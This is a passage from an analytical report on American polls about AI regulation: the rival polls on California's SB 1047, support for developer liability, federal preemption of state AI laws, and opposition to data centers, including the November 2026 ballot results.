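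Low confidence can mean people think the government does too little, which is a reason to want new rules. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters said the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted the government to write new regulations. Someone with that view would have told Pew they lacked confidence and told the Maryland researchers they favored an agency.

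According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters in June 2026 saw big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose the companies and 58% the government. Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland program, similarly concluded from the 2024 study that Americans are wary of regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

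Many voters also see a role for the industry. In the May 2026 Fox poll, 54% said technology companies should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Voters could choose both, and they may have taken "responsibility" to mean a duty to behave well more than the power to write rules. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry was the most common choice, but the three government options together drew 61%, close to the 62% who chose government-led over company-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey.

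People also seem to care who does the regulating. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards in September 2026. Licensing, though, requires the legal power to refuse a release, which independent experts have only if a government gives it to them. The Maryland proposal partly avoided this problem by letting either the government or a verified third party run the tests. Some of its support may therefore have come from people who pictured outside experts in charge and would be less happy with a federal office that answers to the president.

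## Safety duties and legal liability: the rival polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both paid for polls on the bill, and support ranged from 28% to 78%. The polls ran within four months of each other, two within the same nine days, so they show unusually clearly how much a pollster's description of a bill can affect the results.

SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, assess the risk of catastrophic harm before release and be able to shut the model down. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of industry best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor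 Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### The supporters' polls

In California, organizations can sponsor a bill by helping to draft and promote it. The Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, was one sponsor of SB 1047, and its lobbying arm commissioned a poll in May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77% of 800 likely voters supported the proposal, 55% of them strongly. The firm selected people from the voter file and interviewed them by telephone and online.

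Respondents read or heard that companies would have to test the most powerful new AI systems for safety risks before releasing them. If a test showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm (the examples were biological weapons, a power grid failure and financial disruption), the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could hold a company accountable for failing to do either. The description did not name the bill, mention a new state body or include any argument against the proposal. After the firm gave respondents more information about the main provisions, support rose to 82%.

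Another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, hired YouGov to poll voters nationwide. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78% support and 12% opposition among 1,136 registered voters on September 11–13. The sponsor's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), presents this as similar to the California result. But YouGov used almost the same description of the bill as the California poll, adding mainly that the legislature had passed it and that it could affect the whole country. The national poll therefore shows that voters elsewhere respond the same way to the description, but not that the description was fair.

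The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) favors regulation. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports 59% support and 20% opposition among 1,000 Californians questioned on July 9. Respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". They also read arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would create red tape, push companies out of the state and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Opponents also accused supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents' case sound more hostile than persuasive.

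AIPI repeated its survey on August 4–5 with another 1,000 California voters. AIPI's *Poll* reports 65% support and 25% opposition. The American Prospect reports that a third AIPI survey found 70% support later in August. The rise from 59% to 65% could be chance, but the rise to 70% probably isn't. News coverage and the August 15 amendments that softened the bill may have contributed.

One poll, a Latino Community Foundation (2024) survey of 902 people, was funded by two charitable foundations with no obvious stake in the bill. Economic Security Project Action cites the poll's figure of 75% support among Latino voters, but the Latino Community Foundation's announcement does not quote the question. In the July survey, AIPI (2024) found 60% support among Latino respondents, who had read the arguments against the bill.

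### The Chamber of Commerce's poll

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, hired the firm Bold Decision to survey 1,005 likely voters online on August 9–12, a few days after AIPI's second poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

These voters read that the law would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The description ended with the view that such rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. It did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or any other reason for the bill. Just before this question, Bold Decision had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and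 up to 11 million new jobs within five years.

The Chamber told The American Prospect that the language came directly from the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. This defense is partly right, since the bill did include penalties and, at the time of the poll, would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Legislators later removed the division but kept a supervisory board. The reference to small startups is much harder to defend, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to versions of them that someone had spent heavily to adapt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points opponents misrepresented. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

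Rosenblatt's summary also overstates the findings. Rosenblatt writes that voters "express great concern" that a law like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and hurt jobs and the economy, but none of the five published questions asked whether they had that concern. Bold Decision put the argument about jobs and investment into its description of the bill, and Rosenblatt then reported it as the voters' own view.

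### A question written with a critic

In September, AIPI wrote a new set of questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was then at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition among 1,018 likely California voters polled on September 13–14. Support was 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

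The opening question included the bill's full name and listed its requirements for safety protocols, audits and certification, along with a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research. Supporters again warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

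| Poll | Harm named | New state body | Drawbacks named | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Financial disruption, power failure, biological weapons | None | None | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | None | A state regulatory agency | Fines for small startups, loss of companies, investment and jobs | 28% | 46% |
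| YouGov, September | Financial disruption, power failure, biological weapons | None | None | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | A state board | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

The joint poll's 62% is the closest thing to a neutral estimate of support for the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported SB 1047, calls the poll an adversarial collaboration, a test designed jointly by people who disagree. A Guardian column, also sympathetic to the bill, concedes that groups on the bill's side had commissioned or run the favorable polls, and cites the joint poll to answer the charge of bias. Newsom's summary of the bill in his veto message is similar to the joint poll's description, since it mentions safeguards against catastrophic harm and a new state board.

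Still, the joint question was not perfectly balanced. The bill's official name began with "Safe and Secure Innovation", which sounds good to both sides. Concentration of power is a more technical objection than lost jobs, and opponents might have chosen a simpler one in their actual campaign. AIPI also recruited the respondents through online panels, as in its other polls.

Later in the same poll, AIPI presented a longer set of arguments, adding the opponents' points that laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. After reading them, 54% of respondents agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents, while 19% were unsure.

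The names may have mattered most to Democrats. At the start, 68% of them supported the bill, but only 50% sided with its supporters on that question. Among Republicans, the share went from 53% to 47%. The listed critics included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, while the listed supporters included Elon Musk. But siding with a group of people is different from supporting a bill, so the whole 18-point drop among Democrats can't be attributed to the names.

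### Which words moved the answer

AIPI's August poll and the Chamber's are the best pair for measuring how the bill's description affected support, because both surveyed about 1,000 California voters online within the same nine days. Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll, far more than chance could explain. The Chamber questioned likely voters and offered "neutral" as an answer, but neither difference seems large enough to account for the gap.

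The mention of a new agency explains only part of it. In July, AIPI asked about the bill's provisions separately. The main duties on developers, such as testing and emergency shutdown, drew 67% to 74% support, while the Frontier Model Division drew 53%. Only 13% opposed the division and 34% were unsure, so many people probably didn't know what it was. The joint poll mentioned both a state board and lawsuits and still found 62% support.

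Both polls included the warning about companies leaving California, so it doesn't explain the gap either. AIPI attributed it to the bill's opponents and presented it alongside the supporters' reasons for wanting the bill. The Chamber presented the fines for startups as fact and gave no reason why anyone would want the law. Leaving out the bill's purpose was probably the most damaging choice, though only a split-ballot experiment could separate its effect from those of the other choices.

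Leaving out the objections mattered less. Support was 77% in the Binder poll, which included no opposing argument, and between 59% and 70% in AIPI's polls, which did include one. If the differences in samples and dates had no influence, the omission raised support by 7 to 18 points.

Averaging the sponsors' 77% and the Chamber's 28%, as with the Sentience Institute's paired statements, gives about 52%, but there is no reason to expect the distortions in the two polls to cancel out. The sponsors' description of the bill omitted the objections, while the Chamber's omitted the bill's purpose and misdescribed who would pay.

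### Support for legal liability

A duty to test is meant to prevent harm, while liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. The prospect of paying may also lead the company to be more careful. Few pollsters have asked about liability directly, and most of those who have asked favor it or have another stake in the issue.

AIPI's July 2024 survey provides the best comparison of support for liability and support for testing. Seventy percent supported holding developers of large models liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models, and 9% were opposed. Sixty-seven percent supported requiring companies to test whether large models could cause such harm, and 11% were opposed. The same people answered both questions in the same format, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Republicans supported liability by 63% to 12%.

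The liability item was also stricter than AIPI's description of the bill. The bill would have made developers liable if they hadn't taken proper precautions, but the item left out this condition. Someone could agree with it without having considered a careful company whose model causes a disaster anyway. Making such a company pay for the damage is called strict liability, and whether to adopt it is one of the main choices a legislator would face.

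In August 2024, support for liability was 80%. Support for the other provisions that AIPI asked about in both surveys, such as cybersecurity and emergency shutdown, also rose by nine or ten points, so the increase doesn't suggest that people had become keener on liability in particular.

Most voters did not accept liability as a substitute for safety rules. The AI company Anthropic had proposed that the bill hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. In AIPI's August poll, 17% of voters agreed with that approach, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred. At least 63% of voters must therefore have supported liability but not chosen it as the only remedy. Liability, like a ban on more powerful AI, lost most of its support when voters could choose safety standards instead.

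Results for ordinary harm are more mixed. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 59% of adults thought that people harmed by misleading, illegal or faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold liable the AI's developers or the companies deploying it. Another 20% wanted Congress to protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, and 21% were unsure. Among registered voters, 62% chose liability, while Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release.

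This 17-point gap is weak evidence that voters like liability less than testing, because only the liability question offered an alternative policy. The wording of the two options also favored different answers. "Faulty recommendations" could include trivial mistakes, which may have put some people off. But the example given for the liability shield was an AI system that helps someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon, and surprisingly, a fifth of adults still chose the shield.

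Support was slightly higher on a more general question that AIPI asked early in its polling. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create. Many of these voters may have been supporting what they took to be the current law. In the University of Maryland's surveys on testing, majorities found the argument that companies are already liable convincing.

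### Children, chatbots and immunity

Support is highest when the harm is to a child. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked whether parents should be able to take an AI company to court when its products "contributed to" harm to their child, such as suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction. Its *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% agreed.

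A right to sue leaves the final decision to a court, so people can support it without thinking that the company should always pay. Support is lower when polls ask about responsibility itself. DOAR, a trial consulting firm, found that two-thirds of respondents thought chatbot companies should bear responsibility when their systems play a role in a suicide. More than three-quarters supported preventive measures, such as stopping chatbots from discussing suicide methods or passing worrying conversations to a human reviewer. Younger people were less likely than older people to hold the companies responsible, and regular users of AI were less likely than others. If the gap between regular users and others lasts as more people use AI, support for liability could fall.

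In 2026, Illinois legislators considered two opposing bills on AI developers' liability. SB 3444 would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions, such as publishing safety and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reports that the other bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

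The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, polled people in Illinois on whether AI companies should be exempt from liability. Its policy director said that 90% opposed the exemption, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), but he did not describe the sample or give the full question. "Exempt from liability" sounds unconditional, while SB 3444 offered protection only for certain harms and only to companies that met its requirements. The poll may therefore have made the bill look worse than it was, much as the Chamber's description did with SB 1047. However, the requirements were weak enough that many people might have opposed the bill even if it had been described accurately.

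OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April. By mid-May it was telling the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). In California, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that Newsom's veto and a later AI policy report from his administration had stalled serious liability legislation until at least 2026. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, focuses on transparency about catastrophic risks and whistleblower protection.

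None of these liability polls asked people to choose between strict liability and a rule that spares careful companies, or told them how liability might affect prices or the availability of free models. The polls show broad support for holding AI companies responsible for serious harm, but they give legislators little help in writing the rule.

### What a poll on a named bill can establish

Most people who answer a poll on a state bill know little about it beyond what the pollster has just told them. AIPI's July survey suggests how tentative their answers can be. In that survey, 59% supported SB 1047, but only 52% then said that Newsom should sign it, and 47% said that their representatives should vote for it. At least 12% of respondents therefore supported the bill without saying that their representatives should vote for it. Opposition also fell, to about 15%, while the share who were unsure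 rose from 22% to as much as 38%.

YouGov's September poll had the opposite result because its second question had no "not sure" option. Eighty percent said that Newsom should sign the bill and 20% that he should reject it, and Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in its headline. Support was two points higher than in the previous question, and opposition was eight points higher. If nobody changed sides, the people who had been unsure opposed the bill by about four to one.

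A commissioned poll is more informative when its result is inconvenient for the sponsor. The Chamber's poll found no majority against SB 1047, even though its description of the bill left out everything attractive about it. The poll also found 28% support, which contradicts the claim by prominent opponents, quoted in The Guardian, that "literally no one wants this". Similarly, AIPI wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division in the bill, so its finding that barely half of Californians supported the division is more credible.

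The joint poll gives legislators good evidence that a majority would accept SB 1047 after a short and reasonably fair explanation. It is weaker evidence of how people would vote after a long campaign, and it can't show whether they would punish a politician who opposed the bill. In AIPI's July survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who had supported it, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

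## Blocking state AI laws

SB 1047 never became law, but other state AI bills did, and many in the technology industry want Congress to preempt them by passing a federal law that bars states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Voters reject preemption by about three to one in polls by its opponents, while seven in ten want a single national AI policy in polls by the industry. Each side got nearly the same result when it repeated its question, and the two results conflict less than they seem to.

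### Attempts at preemption since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that campaigns for children's safety online, objected that a later version would make states choose between those laws and federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

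Supporters soon tried again. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) mentions a September 2025 bill for another temporary moratorium on state AI laws. In November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork" of state rules, and Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

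Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026, the White House followed up with recommendations that Congress preempt certain state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute, as noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The head of EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws.

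The leading bill in Congress is narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one.

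By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to last, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

### Polls about a ban on state laws

While the Senate was considering the moratorium, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a provision in the budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it.

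Some of these voters may simply have disliked the budget bill. The Institute for Family Studies, which had criticized the moratorium, left the budget out of its question. In June 2025 it had YouGov ask 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed (36% strongly), 18% were in favor (7% strongly) and 27% were not sure.

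In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked about adding a provision to "a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI, this time with no ten-year limit. The result was almost the same, with 57% opposed and 19% in favor. Neither the time limit nor the type of bill seems to matter much to voters. Only a plurality of Trump voters opposed the idea (43%, with 25% in favor and 32% not sure), although the institute says that majorities across parties rejected it.

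The institute's question includes no argument for preemption, such as competition with China or the cost of following many different laws. It still fairly describes the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped state regulation without replacing it with federal rules.

Demand Progress commissioned a more partisan poll from Tavern Research in the same month. It found that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill, while 15% of Democrats and 4% of independents wanted them to support one. The poll also asked whether those leaders should work hard to block "Republicans' policy to prevent states from regulating AI", and Democrats could tell from that wording which side to take. Fifty-six percent of Democrats and 62% of independents said yes. According to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), the 2,257 likely voters had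 first answered questions about whether they trusted technology companies to prioritize safety and about those companies' influence. The group's announcement gives no Republican results on preemption, so the poll is little help in judging the views of voters as a whole.

Two later surveys asked about state power in more positive terms. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that a majority in Massachusetts wanted their state to take the lead on AI safety standards rather than wait for other states or the federal government.

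### Polls about a national standard

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, has paid Morning Consult to ask about the same issue with the opposite framing. Registered voters chose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". In June 2025, 71% of 2,065 voters chose the national policy and 29% chose the states (TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey*, 2025). TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports the same split among 1,978 voters in November.

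These voters couldn't answer "not sure", although 11% to 22% of respondents did on the related November questions that allowed it. The state option also sounds chaotic, since people have to imagine fifty governments all issuing mandates. "Development policy" could mean support for the industry as easily as limits on it, so someone who wants strict federal safety rules and someone who wants almost no rules could both choose the national policy.

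TechNet repeated the question at the end of each survey, after a series of statements that mostly favored national rules. Only one question in between included an argument for state action. Support for the national policy was then 76% in June and 75% in November, only four or five points higher than before the arguments, so the original wording accounts for nearly all of the majority. TechNet's president cited the 76% while Congress was debating whether to pause state AI laws, but did not mention the 71% from before the arguments (Moore 2025).

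TechNet also misreports one of its own questions. It says 68% of voters think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which most people would consider a federal responsibility.

| Poll | Choice offered | For national rules or a ban on state laws | For state authority | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Support or oppose a ten-year ban on state regulation in the budget bill | Not reported | 59% | Not reported |
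| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Support or oppose blocking states for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Support or oppose blocking states through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |

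### How both wordings win a majority

Preemption takes power away from the states and, in some versions, replaces state rules with federal ones. Opponents' poll questions mention only the loss of state power, and "blocking" states sounds like leaving AI unregulated, which few voters want. TechNet asks only about the federal replacement, and one clear set of rules sounds better than fifty.

If the two November polls describe the same public, at least 28% of voters both prefer a single national policy and oppose blocking states from regulating AI. These positions are consistent if a voter wants Congress to write the rules but doesn't want states to stop regulating until it does. In TechNet's November survey, 70% of voters also agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". At least 45% must have both agreed with this and chosen the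 national policy at the end of the survey, so their support for that policy is poor evidence that they want to cancel state laws.

Polls by organizations without a stake also find that people prefer federal leadership. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. A third were unsure, which leaves about 15% for the states. But states can still pass laws when the federal government leads, and 73% of voters in the Common Sense Media poll wanted both to regulate AI. The federal advantage shrinks when a pollster names the institutions. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Congress and the president together led state governments by only nine points.

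The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey included the most useful question on preemption because it also covered timing. Respondents chose which of three views was closest to their own.

| View | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States may set their own AI regulations | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
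| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

The half of voters in the first row can count toward either side:

states may regulate for now = 50% + 20% = 70%

states may not regulate once Congress has acted = 50% + 16% = 66%

Excluding people who were unsure raises these shares to 81% and 77%. The same adjustment to the Institute for Family Studies' polls gives 75% against blocking state laws, and TechNet found 71% for a national policy. A single question therefore produces majorities close to those found by both sides. Most voters don't want states to stop regulating while there is no federal law, but most would accept federal rules replacing state ones later.

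The AI Policy Institute emphasizes the 70% and calls preemption the "weakest-performing proposal" in its survey. That comparison is unfair because preemption's 16% comes from a question with three substantive options, while most of the other proposals were presented with only one alternative or none. It would be just as accurate to emphasize that only 20% of voters want states to keep their full power over AI whatever Congress does. The four-point gap between that option and preemption is within the survey's margin of error.

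The question tells us less about support for the bills now before Congress. The phrase "until Congress passes federal legislation" doesn't specify how strong the federal law must be, or whether stricter state laws could remain in force. Someone who pictured mandatory safety tests might be disappointed by the "minimally burdensome" standard that the White House wants. Many of the 50% might accept Trahan's floor preemption, but they might also accept a law that replaced state rules entirely. None of these pollsters asked people to choose between the two, although supporters of a federal law are now divided over that choice.

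The 2025 moratorium is an easier case because it would have blocked state AI laws first and left federal rules for later, while half of voters chose the opposite order.

### When the question names children

Opponents of preemption often argue that it would cancel state laws protecting children. In the Common Sense Media poll, 59% opposed the ten-year provision, but 70% said Congress should not prohibit state AI and technology laws because doing so could roll back protections for children and teenagers. Opposition was 11 points higher when the question mentioned children. Among Republicans, it was 18 points higher, at 68% compared with 50%.

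Part of that increase probably comes from giving people a reason to object, whatever the reason is. In the same poll, 81% agreed that AI brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That is 22 points more than the share who opposed the moratorium in the plain question, although the statement doesn't mention children. It asks for agreement, describes the moratorium in its opponents' terms and reassures people that AI is "exciting". Among Republicans, 78% agreed with it, so at least 9% of them agreed while also supporting the provision it criticizes.

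The Institute for Family Studies got a much more lopsided result in September 2025. It asked 2,000 adults which should be the higher priority for Congress: preventing state AI laws that could burden companies and slow the industry's growth, or passing guardrails to protect children from harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. Ninety percent chose the guardrails. The institute put the options in random order, but the choice was still uneven because it set burdens on companies against harms to children as serious as suicide. Congress could also do both, by passing national protections for children and barring other state AI laws.

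A politician can't treat the 90% as opposition to preemption, and even the 11-point difference may not apply to a bill that leaves children's protections in place. Trump promised in November 2025 that a federal standard would protect children, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws for minors. Nobody has tested how much opposition remains once voters know that children would still be protected. The Institute for Family Studies' three-to-one result, from questions that didn't mention children, suggests that considerable opposition would remain.

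### Effects on candidates

Demand Progress found that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed preemption. People aren't very good at predicting how one issue will affect their vote. It's also odd that 14% of independents said such a member would become more attractive to them, when only 4% wanted Democratic leaders to support preemption.

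Toscano and Stone used a better design in their survey of almost 6,200 people. Each person heard about one congressional candidate, whose party and position the researchers picked at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI regulation, or speed up permits for power plants serving data centers. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

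Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, including among Republican voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about preemption, and those in Democratic states preferred Republican candidates who supported it, possibly because they trust Congress more than their own legislatures. Toscano and Stone conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", but their result in Democratic states contradicts this.

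That result should also be treated with caution, because dividing 6,200 people by position, candidate's party, type of state and respondents' own politics leaves an average of about 170 in each group. The researchers also recruited extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan, so the groups in Democratic states were probably even smaller.

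## Limits on data centers, in polls and at the ballot box

Limits on data centers are the one AI-related proposal that American voters have decided directly. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and handle much of the rest of the internet. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and voted against the centers in 40. Pollsters had found the same opposition all year, so on this issue survey answers can be compared with votes.

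### Opposition to a local data center

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll called randomly dialed telephone numbers and asked 1,397 adults about "the building of an AI data center in your community". Sixty-five percent were opposed, 24% were in favor and 11% had no opinion. Majorities of Democrats (78%), independents (66%) and Republicans (56%) were opposed. Opposition was 72% among women, 58% among men and 56% even in households earning more than $200,000 a year.

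Quinnipiac then read opponents three possible reasons and let them choose as many as they liked. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list included nothing about AI itself, such as lost jobs or loss of control, so the results can't show how many people dislike what the buildings are for. Supporters heard a different list, and 77% of them chose job creation.

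The question came after about twenty others on AI, including whether it would destroy jobs, which could have made people suspicious. A second poll suggests that the earlier questions didn't create the majority. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* describes a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, with topics ranging from the presidential primaries to the World Cup. Sixty-three percent opposed data centers in or near their community, 27% supported them and 10% were neutral.

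Opposition had risen fast since December 2025, when Emerson found 42% opposed and 33% in favor, leaving 25% neutral. By July the neutral share had fallen by 15 points and support by six, so on balance most of the new opposition came from people who had been neutral.

Emerson's results by education are harder to trust. Opposition was 79% among people with postgraduate degrees and 37% among those with a high school degree. Quinnipiac found almost no gap, with 67% opposed among people with a four-year degree and 64% among everyone else. The groups don't match exactly, since Quinnipiac's second one includes people with some college, but the difference is large enough to suggest that at least one poll reached an unusual set of less educated respondents.

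Other polls found similar levels of opposition. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May, and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites NBC News' exit poll of November voters. The Annenberg figure is from its summer survey.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Opposed to a data center in their community |
|---|---|---|---|
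| Quinnipiac | March | Adults | 65% |
| Gallup | May | Adults | About 70% |
| Annenberg | June–July | Adults | 61% |
| Emerson | July | Likely voters | 63% |
| NBC News exit poll | November | Voters | 76% |

The exit poll has the highest figure, perhaps because opposition kept growing during the campaign or because midterm voters differ from other adults.

### From a local site to a national moratorium

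ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which about two-thirds of adults opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States. The share opposed to local ones was higher, but not very different. Ipsos used a probability panel, so this is good evidence that the objection goes beyond people's own neighborhoods.

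But people can oppose construction without wanting a law against it. The closest question to one about a wider ban comes from an October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, and they were a central issue in its Senate race, so its residents had heard more about the subject than most Americans. The word "temporary" may also have raised support, as it seems to have done for pauses on AI development.

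A national moratorium is already before Congress. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which is separate from Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence. Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, explains that it would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers above a certain electricity load until Congress had passed laws of three kinds:

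- a federal review of AI products before release, to check that they don't threaten people's welfare, their rights or "the future of humanity";
- measures to share the wealth from AI and prevent it from displacing workers;
- limits on the data centers themselves, so that they don't raise utility bills or harm the environment, and so that communities can refuse them.

The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware to countries without similar rules. It uses data centers as leverage to get AI models regulated. A voter who cares only about electricity costs would still have to wait for Congress to settle the other two subjects before construction could resume.

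None of these polls described the bill to respondents. Two-thirds opposition to new data centers suggests that most people would be open to a moratorium, but the bill's conditions on union jobs, subsidies and chip exports would give them new reasons to object. Support also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% chose a local ban over unregulated data centers, but 38% chose the same ban over regulated ones. A moratorium that ends once regulation is in place might appeal both to people who favor a ban and to those who prefer regulated data centers, or a rival bill offering regulation without the moratorium might win most of them over.

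### The votes of November 3, 2026

Bonatesta (2026) sorts the 41 measures by state in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Ohio had 21 of them, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban on data centers | 5 |
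| Approved a partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium on data center development | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a requirement for voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
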